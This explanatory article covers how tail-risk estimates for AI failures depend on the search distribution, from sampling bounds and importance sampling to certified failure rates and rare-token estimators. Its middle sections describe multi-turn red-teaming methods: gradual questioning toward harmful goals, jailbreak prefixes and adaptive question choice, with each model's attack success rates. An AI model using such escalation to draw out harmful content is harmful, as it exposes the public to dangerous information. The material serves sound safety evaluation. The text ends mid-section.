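# How tail-risk estimates for AI behavior depend on the search distribution

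## What a tail-risk estimate measures and what it assumes

A tail-risk estimate is a prediction of how often an AI system will fail in ways too rare for ordinary testing to show, such as a chatbot giving instructions for building a weapon or a coding agent deleting a customer's database. Developers and regulators want these estimates before release, when evaluators have run thousands or perhaps millions of tests and the system is about to receive billions of requests. Evaluators sample inputs, or outputs the system could produce, look for failures, and calculate the estimate from what they find. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of sample as much as on the system. If the sample leaves out the cases where the system fails, the estimate will be too low, and the test results may not show that anything is missing.

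### Small rates and large numbers

ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. OpenAI's products had passed a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Some of the inputs that matter most are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that share is about 250,000 messages.

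The simplest way to measure a failure rate is naive sampling: drawing inputs from the same distribution as real use and counting the failures. For an event of probability ε, the relative error of the count after n draws is about 1/√(nε). Owen (2018) concludes in the simulation lecture *Monte Carlo* that an error of 10% takes about 100/ε draws, which is a hundred billion draws for a one-in-a-billion event. With far fewer than 1/ε draws, the count is almost always zero, and Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero gives no way to tell a rate of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

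A zero does still set an upper limit. Suppose that every test fails independently with the same probability p. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise, so one can ask how large p may be before the chance of a clean run drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to 3. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would find no failures. Kaur (2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With zero harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174.

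If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 3 in 100,000, which still allows 30,000 failures over a billion queries. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion tests with no failures.

Even these figures assume that the tests are independent, but test authors often write a few templates and vary them. Kaur uses the standard survey correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 100,000 tests are equivalent to about 29,000 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 10 in 100,000. Kaur considers substituting this smaller number a rough heuristic and prefers to model the correlation directly, but both methods raise the limit.

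### Which input arrives, and which output the model samples

A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Two kinds of chance therefore enter into a failure: which query arrives, and which reply the model samples. Let P(x) be the probability of query x in the target distribution, meaning the distribution for which the evaluator wants the failure rate, such as next month's user queries. Let r(x) be the elicitation probability, the chance that this one fixed query makes the model produce the failure. The overall rate is the average of r(x) over the queries:

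failure rate = Σ P(x) · r(x)

A failure rate of one in a million can arise because one query in a million always produces the failure, or because every query produces it one time in a million. An evaluator who draws fresh queries and takes a single reply to each cannot tell these two systems apart. But anyone who learns the bad query can trigger the first system's failure at will, and if that query becomes a thousand times more common, so does the failure. The second system's failure rate does not depend on which queries it receives.

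Most safety evaluations vary the inputs and take only one or a few replies to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave several safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful one. After 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% had drawn at least one. The 74% is not a failure rate, since a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply on each sample has a 63% chance of being counted. It does show that many requests whose most likely reply is harmless have a small positive r(x). Wu and Hilton study the opposite extreme, small models that always give their top-ranked output, so r(x) is either 0 or 1 and the only randomness is in the input.

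Readers may mistake a published rate per prompt for a rate per response. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that, with five responses sampled for each of 328 held-out prompts, 4 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. These counts give a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

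### The search distribution and the judge

Evaluators seldom sample from the target distribution. When looking for failures, they sample from a search distribution, such as a benchmark, a log of old conversations, or the prompts that a team of attackers comes up with. The attackers' prompts come from an attack distribution, even if the attackers think they are hunting for single inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, the people or programs trying to make a system misbehave, as a process that produces inputs and has some probability of success even if it has not yet succeeded. That probability describes the red team's inputs and applies to users' inputs only if something connects the two.

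The judge is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once someone has specified the distribution of attack goals, the conditions of attack and the true criteria for success. The judge is an imperfect stand-in for those criteria. A judge that also flags borderline replies yields a higher rate for the same model.

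When tests find no failures, the dangerous error is a failure the judge missed. If the judge recognizes only a random half of all failures, 100,000 tests with no detected failures limit the true rate to 6 in 100,000 instead of 3. If it never recognizes some type of failure, the tests set no limit on that type. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, where a cheap automated judge does part of the labelling. Their guarantee holds only if every true failure has some minimum chance of being checked against the correct label.

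### Sampling from one distribution to learn about another

Under certain conditions an evaluator can search where failures are common and still calculate how common they are in the target distribution. The method is importance sampling. The evaluator draws from a proposal distribution Q, a search distribution with known probabilities, and multiplies each failure found by its importance weight, P(x)/Q(x), so that a failure which the proposal makes a thousand times too frequent counts for a thousandth. Here x can be an input or an output. With F for the failure region, the set of all x that count as the failure, the identity is

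Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)], both sums running over the x in F

The failure rate equals a weighted average over draws from the proposal distribution Q, so sampling from Q can estimate it. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million under the target distribution and one in a hundred under Q. Ten thousand draws from Q produce about 100 failures, each with weight 1/10,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 draws gives about one in a million. Sampling directly from the target distribution would probably take about a million draws to produce the failure once.

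The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if the proposal distribution Q gives positive probability to every failure that the target can produce (Owen's lecture gives a one-line proof). If Q cannot produce some of those failures, the expected estimate is too low by their total probability under the target. Angell and colleagues require Q to be able to produce every output that the target can, harmful or not. An evaluator who does not know in advance which outputs are failures can verify only this stricter condition, and can meet it by mixing a little of the target distribution into Q.

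Meeting the condition does not make a single estimate trustworthy. Add to the example a second failure, also with a target probability of one in a million, to which the proposal gives only one in a billion. In 10,000 draws the evaluator has one chance in 100,000 of meeting it. Nearly every run will report one in a million, half the true total, while the odd run that does find it reports a failure rate of around 10%. The average over all runs is correct and almost no individual run is. This is under-coverage: the proposal gives part of the failure region far too little probability compared with the target. (How widely such estimates scatter, and whether the observed weights give any warning, is a subject of its own.)

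Owen shows the same thing happening to an automated method, the cross-entropy method, which keeps moving the proposal toward the failures found so far. In his example, it estimates the probability that the larger of two independent, normally distributed numbers exceeds 6. The failure region has two equal parts, one for each number, but the method settles on one of them and gives about half the correct probability. Owen's remedy is a mixture with one component for each way of failing "that we know of". Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling over inputs is at least as hard as finding a failing input, and that the estimate will probably be zero if the search finds none.

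Calculating the weights also requires knowing each prompt's probability under both the search distribution and the deployment distribution. Nobody can specify the probability that a human red-teamer would type a given prompt, or that a user will type it next month. Li and colleagues also allow test inputs to come from a different distribution than deployment, but they require the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities to be known and bounded. Testers can meet this requirement when they design the sampling themselves, starting from a target distribution they can already sample from.

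### The part of deployment that the tests never reach

Suppose now that the tests reach only part of what users will do. Let b be the share of deployment queries that the tests had no chance of including, and assume that the tests sample the remainder faithfully. If the tested part fails at rate t and the untested part at rate u, then

failure rate = (1 − b) · t + b · u

With n clean tests, t is at most about 3/n. The tests give no information about u, which may be as high as 1. The overall limit is therefore (1 − b) · 3/n + b, which never drops below b no matter how many tests the evaluator adds.

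| Clean tests | Limit if b = 0 | Limit if b = 0.01% | Limit if b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.309% | 0.399% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.013% | 0.103% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00003% | 0.01003% | 0.10003% |

For 100,000 clean tests, an untested share of one query in a thousand raises the limit about 34-fold, from 0.003% to about 0.103%. In a billion queries, this raises the number of possible failures from 30,000 to just over a million. We cannot tell from the tests which column applies, because the probability of a clean run, (1 − t)^n, does not depend on b or u. A clean run is equally likely whether b is zero or 10%. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless some assumption links them.

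Setting u = 1 is extremely pessimistic, since no real system fails on every query its testers happened to omit. If the untested queries instead fail at most ten times as often as the tested ones, an untested share of 0.1% raises the limit by less than 1%. But this result depends on the factor of ten, which has to be justified by something other than the tests. The factor is plausible when the omitted queries are ordinary questions on ordinary subjects, but much less plausible when attackers pick queries because they cause failures, or when, in a case that Alignment Research Center considers, a system is set off by one particular input that the testers do not know about or cannot construct.

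In principle, an evaluator could measure b directly by taking a random sample of real traffic and counting the queries that fall outside the tested part. The 3/n rule applies here too, so b may still be 0.1% even if none of 3,000 logged queries falls outside. The evaluator also needs a usable definition of "outside", which hardly exists for free text. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries using measures of textual similarity, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't match everyday use, but it doesn't give a value for b or show how close the benchmarks come to the prompts of real attackers.

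### A failure exists, a failure is this frequent, no failure exists

One reproduced failure is enough to show that a system can fail, provided that the judge is right about the output. This holds however the tester found the input and however unlikely the input is in real use.

A claim about frequency needs a stated target distribution, a sample drawn from it or reweighted to it, and a judge with known errors. A high attack success rate shows that failures exist and gives their frequency among the attacks tried, which may be far from their frequency among users. The number of trials is also easy to get wrong. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts are not independent. Clean results can be good evidence about frequency when the rates being compared are high enough. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean results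 favor a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favor 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

Li and colleagues give a method for bounding how often kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen will occur. The tester runs sessions one after another, records whether each contains a new kind of failure, and stops once the chance that the next session will contain one is provably below a threshold. On a collection of real coding-agent sessions with 538 categories of failure, getting that chance below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Unseen kinds of failure may well remain at that point, and the guarantee covers only the chance that the next session will show one.

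No number of clean tests can show that a system has no failures, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests, 3/n, is always above zero. Showing that would require checking every possible input or proving it mathematically. The Alignment Research Center notes that, for arbitrary programs, even estimating such probabilities accurately is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method. If a developer tests 520 prompts for a harm with a true rate near one in 10,000 and all come back clean, Kaur advises reporting the upper limit, one in 174, instead of saying that testers observed no harmful outputs.

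## Certified failure rates for conversations drawn from a specified distribution

Testers cannot sample future users, but they can specify a distribution of prompts, sample from it exactly, and prove bounds on the failure rate under it. Researchers call the result a certificate. The search and target distributions are then the same by definition, so testers don't need importance weights to correct for a mismatch. It remains an open question how closely the specified distribution resembles what users or attackers do.

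Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify failure rates for whole conversations drawn from a specified distribution. An attacker whose direct request would be refused can often get the same thing through a series of milder questions, and tests of single prompts miss this.

### Building and judging the conversations

The researchers start with 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Of these, 28 concern chemical and biological harms and 40 concern cybercrime. For each goal, three language models name ten people or books connected with it, such as Alfred Nobel for a goal about explosives, and write five questions about each. After removing duplicates, the researchers randomly keep 20 of these people or books, which gives 100 questions per goal. They link two questions if a small language model scores their similarity in meaning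 between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower cutoff keeps linked questions related, and the upper one rules out near-duplicates.

A conversation consists of five different questions, asked in order, with the earlier exchanges left in view. A hundred questions allow about nine billion such sequences. Wang and colleagues use four rules to assign probabilities to them:

- Random order with jailbreaks: each question comes at random from those not yet used. It has a 20% chance of carrying a jailbreak prefix, a text meant to talk the model out of its safety training, so about two conversations in three contain at least one.
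- Related path: the sampler picks the last question at random and walks backward along the links, so that neighboring questions are on related subjects.
- Path to the goal: the sampler walks the same way, but the last question must closely resemble the harmful goal.
- Adaptive: the sampler starts at a random question and follows links forward. After an answer, it gives questions at least as close to the goal 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, it favors questions further from the goal by the same factor.

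For each goal and each rule, the researchers sample 50 conversations independently. Another model, GPT-4o, judges each conversation and counts it as a failure if any of its five replies reveals the content described in the harmful goal.

### From a count to an interval

The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, turns the count into an interval. Suppose k of n conversations fail. The lower limit p_L is the failure rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

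Σ C(n, i) · p_L^i · (1 − p_L)^(n − i) = 0.025, summing from i = k to n

Σ C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n − i) = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n conversations fail. In repeated use, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

With 9 failures in 50 conversations, the observed rate is 18%. The 95% interval runs from 8.6% to 31.4%. At a true rate of 8.6%, nine or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 31.4%, nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%. This is slightly looser than the 6% given by the 3/n rule, because the method splits the 5% error evenly between the two sides.

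The method requires independent draws with the same chance of failure, which the sampling program guarantees. Two conversations can share questions and still be independent, because the certificate applies only to this set of 100 questions. Under the adaptive rule, the model's replies affect the rest of a conversation but not the next one.

### What changes when only the distribution changes

Wang and colleagues tested six models that were current in 2025. For cybercrime, the median limits over the 40 goals were:

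| Model | Random order with jailbreaks | Related path | Path to the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
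| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the limits under random order match 9 failures in 50, and those under the adaptive rule match 23. The model, judge and questions stayed the same, but the typical failure rate rose from 18% to 46%, and the two intervals do not overlap. The random-order certificate gives a valid 95% interval, but someone who saw only that certificate would not know that a slightly cleverer rule for choosing questions produces failures more than twice as often.

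The direction of the change also depends on the model. Jailbreak prefixes did little against the safer models but worked well on DeepSeek-R1, whose highest limits come from random order. Comparisons between models also change with the distribution. On chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large have identical limits of 55.4–82.1% under random order, but under the adaptive rule DeepSeek-R1 drops to 21.2–48.8% and Mistral Large only to 45.2–73.5%. Nova Premier did best overall, largely because its built-in filters block risky content. Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, funded the study and employs three of the study's six authors.

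Earlier certificates from the same University of Illinois group had also changed with the prompt distribution. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) took sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as "male" or "female", added a randomly drawn prefix, and bounded the probability that the replies show no bias. Their method, LLMCert-B, also used 50 samples per certificate. With prefixes of random tokens (words or pieces of words), Mistral 7B's average lower and upper bounds were 92% and 100% on 250 gender-related prompt sets. With prefixes that mixed and slightly garbled known jailbreaks, they fell to 22% and 42%. GPT-4 gave unbiased replies 99.9% of the time when the main jailbreak was left intact, but its bounds under the mixtures were 80% and 96%.

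The random prefixes also clearly under-cover what an attacker would do. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the prefix distribution gives a positive probability to every jailbreak of the chosen length, including undiscovered ones. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a prefix of 20 tokens, any particular string has a probability of about one in 10^90, so sampling will effectively never draw an attacker's best string, even though the certificate formally covers it.

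### What the proof covers

A certificate bounds the failure rate of one model, for one harmful goal, under one rule for drawing conversations and according to one judge. The judge's mistakes can distort the measured rate by more than the sampling error. In LLMCert-B, the detector for gender bias agreed with human raters in 76% of cases. If that agreement held for the sampled replies, the detector's failure rate could differ from the human raters' by up to 24 percentage points, while the narrowest intervals in the study are 7 or 8 points wide.

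The limits in the table are medians, so about half of the goals have upper limits at least that high. Each interval has a 5% chance of error. Anyone who wants all 40 intervals to hold at once can divide the permitted error by 40, which raises the upper limit after 50 clean conversations from 7.1% to 13.7%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same correction when selecting among many candidate prompts for an automated judge, because the search may turn up a prompt that did well only by chance.

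A certified rate applies to the specified distribution, so the failure rate in use also depends on how often real conversations resemble those in that distribution. Suppose one real conversation in a million follows the adaptive rule on a cybercrime goal, and all the others are harmless. The limits of 31.8% and 60.7% for gpt-oss-120b then imply between 0.3 and 0.6 failures per million conversations. If one conversation in a hundred follows the rule, the figure is 10,000 times higher.

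The upper limit bounds an average over random conversations, not the worst case. If all nine billion sequences were equally likely, a failure rate of 7.1% would mean about 640 million harmful ones, and an attacker needs only one. A popular account of the work by some of its authors, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, can mislead readers on this point because it criticizes existing benchmarks for lacking "confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks". The paper itself claims that a lower limit of 40% means that at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger a catastrophic reply, but this follows only if all sequences are equally likely. Under the path rules they are not, so a smaller number of likely sequences could account for the whole 40%.

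A worst-case guarantee requires a lower limit on safety across all conversation states, which 50 random conversations cannot supply. If every turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.99 and five turns, that is 95%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by grouping the states into clusters and finding the worst route between them.

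Fifty conversations also give little information about rare failures, and the lower limit on the failure rate stays at zero until a failure appears. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid this problem for a single fixed prompt. They explore the tree of possible replies token by token, favor branches that look likely to turn harmful, and add up the model's probabilities for the harmful branches they find. Unexplored branches can only add to the sum, so it is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, with no sampling error.

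In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a reply counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave an interval of 0% to 4.9% for the failure rate. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million, but the upper limit was still about 80,000 times that.

### Exchangeability in conformal guarantees

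Conformal risk control gives a similar-looking guarantee for data that nobody generated from a written rule. Suppose a developer has n labelled replies from past use and a filter with adjustable strictness. The developer picks the most lenient setting at which

(harmful replies let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the failure rate that the developer will accept. The expected failure rate on the next case is then at most α, provided, as *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) notes, that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, so the next case is no more likely to be a bad one than any of the cases already collected. The added 1 allows for the possibility that it fails.

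With 999 past cases and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine harmful replies. A target of one in a million needs at least 999,999 past cases, even if the filter catches every harmful reply among them. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of past cases the developer might have collected. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that the setting chosen from one particular set can have a true failure rate above the target α.

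Exchangeability fails when future users behave differently from past ones. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the expected failure rate is then at most the target α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The distance raises the limit as much as an equal share of untested traffic would. With a distance of 5%, a 1% target becomes a limit of 6%. This is tolerable for common errors, but with a distance of just 0.1%, a one-in-a-million target becomes a limit of about one in a thousand.

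In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, using tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases, and readjusting the threshold after each labelled answer did not help at any of seven step sizes. These were hard cases, since the models' error rates on the new data were above the target before any filtering. When the data changed gradually, readjustment cut the share of violations from 60% to 4%. A monitor that received the correct answer for every case rightly certified none of the 16 transfers. Developers can therefore detect a shift, but only with labels from the new distribution.

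### Criticizing and replacing a written distribution

Certificates over written distributions make no claim about real traffic, so they don't depend on exchangeability with it. Their defenders can add that every safety test samples from some distribution, that red teams and benchmark authors rarely state theirs, and that a stated distribution can be criticized and replaced. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce *Lumos*, a programming language in which testers write a prompt distribution as a short program. They object that earlier certificates mixed the distribution into custom scripts, which policymakers and safety researchers who are not engineers could not audit. They use Lumos to rewrite the related-path rule and to certify new properties. In one certificate, Qwen3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

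The results for gpt-oss-120b support this reply. A critic who thinks random order is naive can write the adaptive rule, run 50 more conversations per goal, and measure how much the choice mattered. Wang and colleagues also varied their settings on one goal. Changing the number of questions or the similarity cutoffs made little difference, but longer conversations raised the limits for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. The five-turn limits therefore probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve against these models.

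The four certificates together also bound the success rate of attackers who mix the four rules in unknown proportions. That rate is a weighted average of the four rates, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. For a goal with the limits that gpt-oss-120b has in the table, it lies between 8.6% and 60.7% with at least 80% confidence, since each of the four intervals may be wrong 5% of the time. The success rate of an attacker who uses a fifth rule can fall outside this range. For ordinary users, the developer's logs are a better source than invented questions, and replayed real traffic can replace the written distribution.

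## Rare next-word predictions in small language models

A written distribution also lets researchers test the estimators, if the system is small enough to measure its true failure rate by brute force. Wu and Hilton ran such a test on three small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with one, two and four layers. The "failure" is a harmless event in which the model outputs a target token that the researchers picked at random. Each model always outputs the token with the highest score, or logit.

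The inputs come from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, one produces English words in random order, and one fills an alphabet-book pattern ("A for ..., R for ...") with random words. A program draws the token at each position independently, from a list with fixed probabilities. The evaluator can therefore calculate the exact probability P(x) of a whole input by multiplying its tokens' probabilities.

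To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often it output each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per setting, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimator to roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Naive sampling usually doesn't produce the target even once in that many calls. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

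Even these reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion draws. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark with a new estimator and put the standard error of the reference value at 48% for such a token and 15% for a one-in-100-million token.

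### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the four original estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but makes helpful tokens more likely. For token v at position i, the proposal probability is

Q_i(v) ∝ P_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T)

Here s_i(v) is the average amount by which placing v at position i raises the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the scores change the distribution. The algorithm starts with all scores at zero and draws 256 inputs. It then updates the scores using the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit responds to a change in each token, and draws the next 256 inputs from the new proposal. After 256 rounds, it averages the importance-sampling estimates from every round.

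ITGIS works well if the effects of separate tokens on the logit are roughly additive. Suppose instead that the target appears only when the last two tokens are identical, and that all tokens are equally common. Then no token at either position raises the logit more than any other on average, so the scores stay equal and the proposal never moves away from the original distribution.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once. With M(x) for the target's logit on input x, its proposal is

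Q(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input, in the long run, in proportion to Q(x). Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048. Since the importance weight is proportional to exp(−M(x)/T), the estimate is a weighted share of the visited inputs:

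estimate = [sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over visited inputs that trigger the target] / [the same sum over all visited inputs]

MHIS can find combinations of tokens that ITGIS misses, but it relies on the walks reaching every important part of the failure region in the steps allowed. A walk changes one token at a time, so it may never reach a second group of triggering inputs that lies several unhelpful changes away.

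Both proposals meet the formal condition for an unbiased estimate because an exponential is never zero. In Parulekar and Liu's plots, however, both methods often find no trigger for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

The other two estimators work even if the model never outputs the target token during sampling. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations (its internal numbers) or to its logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target.

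Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each sampled input, treats this gap as normally distributed, and calculates the probability that the gap closes. The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Under a normal curve, the probability of a value at least 6 standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion, and at 5.5 standard deviations it is 19 times higher. In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says that a normal curve fitted to the bulk of the logits did not capture their tails, and that this failure led to the next method.

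Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the 512 activations in the model's last layer. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and store the activations.
2. Rescale them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
4. Split each stored activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
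5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of combinations that produce the target.

Step 5 yields n² combinations, about 4.3 billion, which equals the number of brute-force samples used to compute the reference values. Sorting the *a* parts lets the algorithm count the successes without checking every pair.

The method assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if b shrinks whenever a is extreme in either direction, the two are uncorrelated, but step 5 will pair extreme values of a with large values of b, a combination that never occurs in the model. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improves with many more samples but levels off at lower accuracy than the importance-sampling methods. The extra samples don't remove the error caused by the independence assumption.

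QLD also improves most on naive sampling when a and b contribute about equally to the target. Wu and Hilton show this for two normally distributed parts and a failure of probability p. QLD needs about 1/p samples if a alone decides the outcome, the same as naive sampling, but only about 1/√p if the two parts matter equally. For a one-in-a-billion event, that means about a billion samples in the first case and about 32,000 in the second.

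### A ranking that needed the true answers

Wu and Hilton score the estimators with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate e, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The error score is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so the same ratio gets the same score however rare the output is. The score penalizes underestimates more heavily, giving 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite score.

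Because of the zeros, the researchers could not score the raw estimates. They first replaced each estimate e with a·e^c + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to minimize the loss against the true rates. They fitted the correction separately for each method and distribution, and left out each token in turn when scoring it. The averages over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better; "constant" means giving the same best guess for every token, which is what naive sampling amounts to here):

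| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and GLD barely beats the constant. ITGIS does best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which for the four-layer model correspond to a typical error of about a factor of 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant.

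These averages combine very different results across distributions. On the alphabet-book inputs with the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55, while ITGIS scored 2.30, little better than the constant's 2.50. On Spanish text with the two-layer model, ITGIS did better, scoring 1.10 to MHIS's 2.31. On hexadecimal strings with the four-layer model, no method scored below 2.08, compared with 2.48 for the constant. In each case, the evaluator knew the input distribution exactly but could not tell beforehand which method would work.

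The correction is a more serious problem for anyone using these methods. Its constant b turns every zero into the same small positive number, and the best value for that number depends on the true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that an evaluator with a real system would not know those rates, since the evaluator is trying to find them. The table therefore shows how informative the estimates are after calibration, and an evaluator with only the raw numbers would learn less.

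### When search must fail

Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation more promising, and they give a theoretical example in which search fails. Suppose that a model applies SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and that one particular output counts as the failure. Finding an input that produces this output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling will return zero. But the probability is still easy to estimate. It is 1 in 2^256 if the output behaves like 256 fair coin flips.

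The same holds for less extreme cases. If the failure is any hash that begins with 40 zero bits, its probability is about one in a trillion. No known search for such a hash does better than trying inputs one after another, but we can estimate the probability without any trials by treating each bit as a coin flip.

The calculation is reliable only if the coin-flip assumption holds. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for patterns in SHA-256, and no trained network has had comparable scrutiny. Importance sampling also produces actual inputs that trigger the failure, which anyone can check, whereas QLD produces only combinations of activations, some of which may not correspond to any input.

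Extrapolation has an advantage when nobody can write down the input probabilities, as with a log of real conversations. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that GLD and QLD need only samples, so evaluators could apply them unchanged to other input distributions. But nobody has shown that either method works on real conversations. The benchmark's tokens are independent, unlike words in real text, and its failures are single tokens, which a simple filter could block.

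### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Adaptive multilevel splitting takes a different route to rare events. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought it from statistics to neural networks, mainly image classifiers. It requires a score s(x) that shows how close an input is to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For an image classifier, the score can be the margin by which the strongest wrong label beats the right one. With rising levels L_1 < L_2 < ... < L_K = 0, the failure probability is a product:

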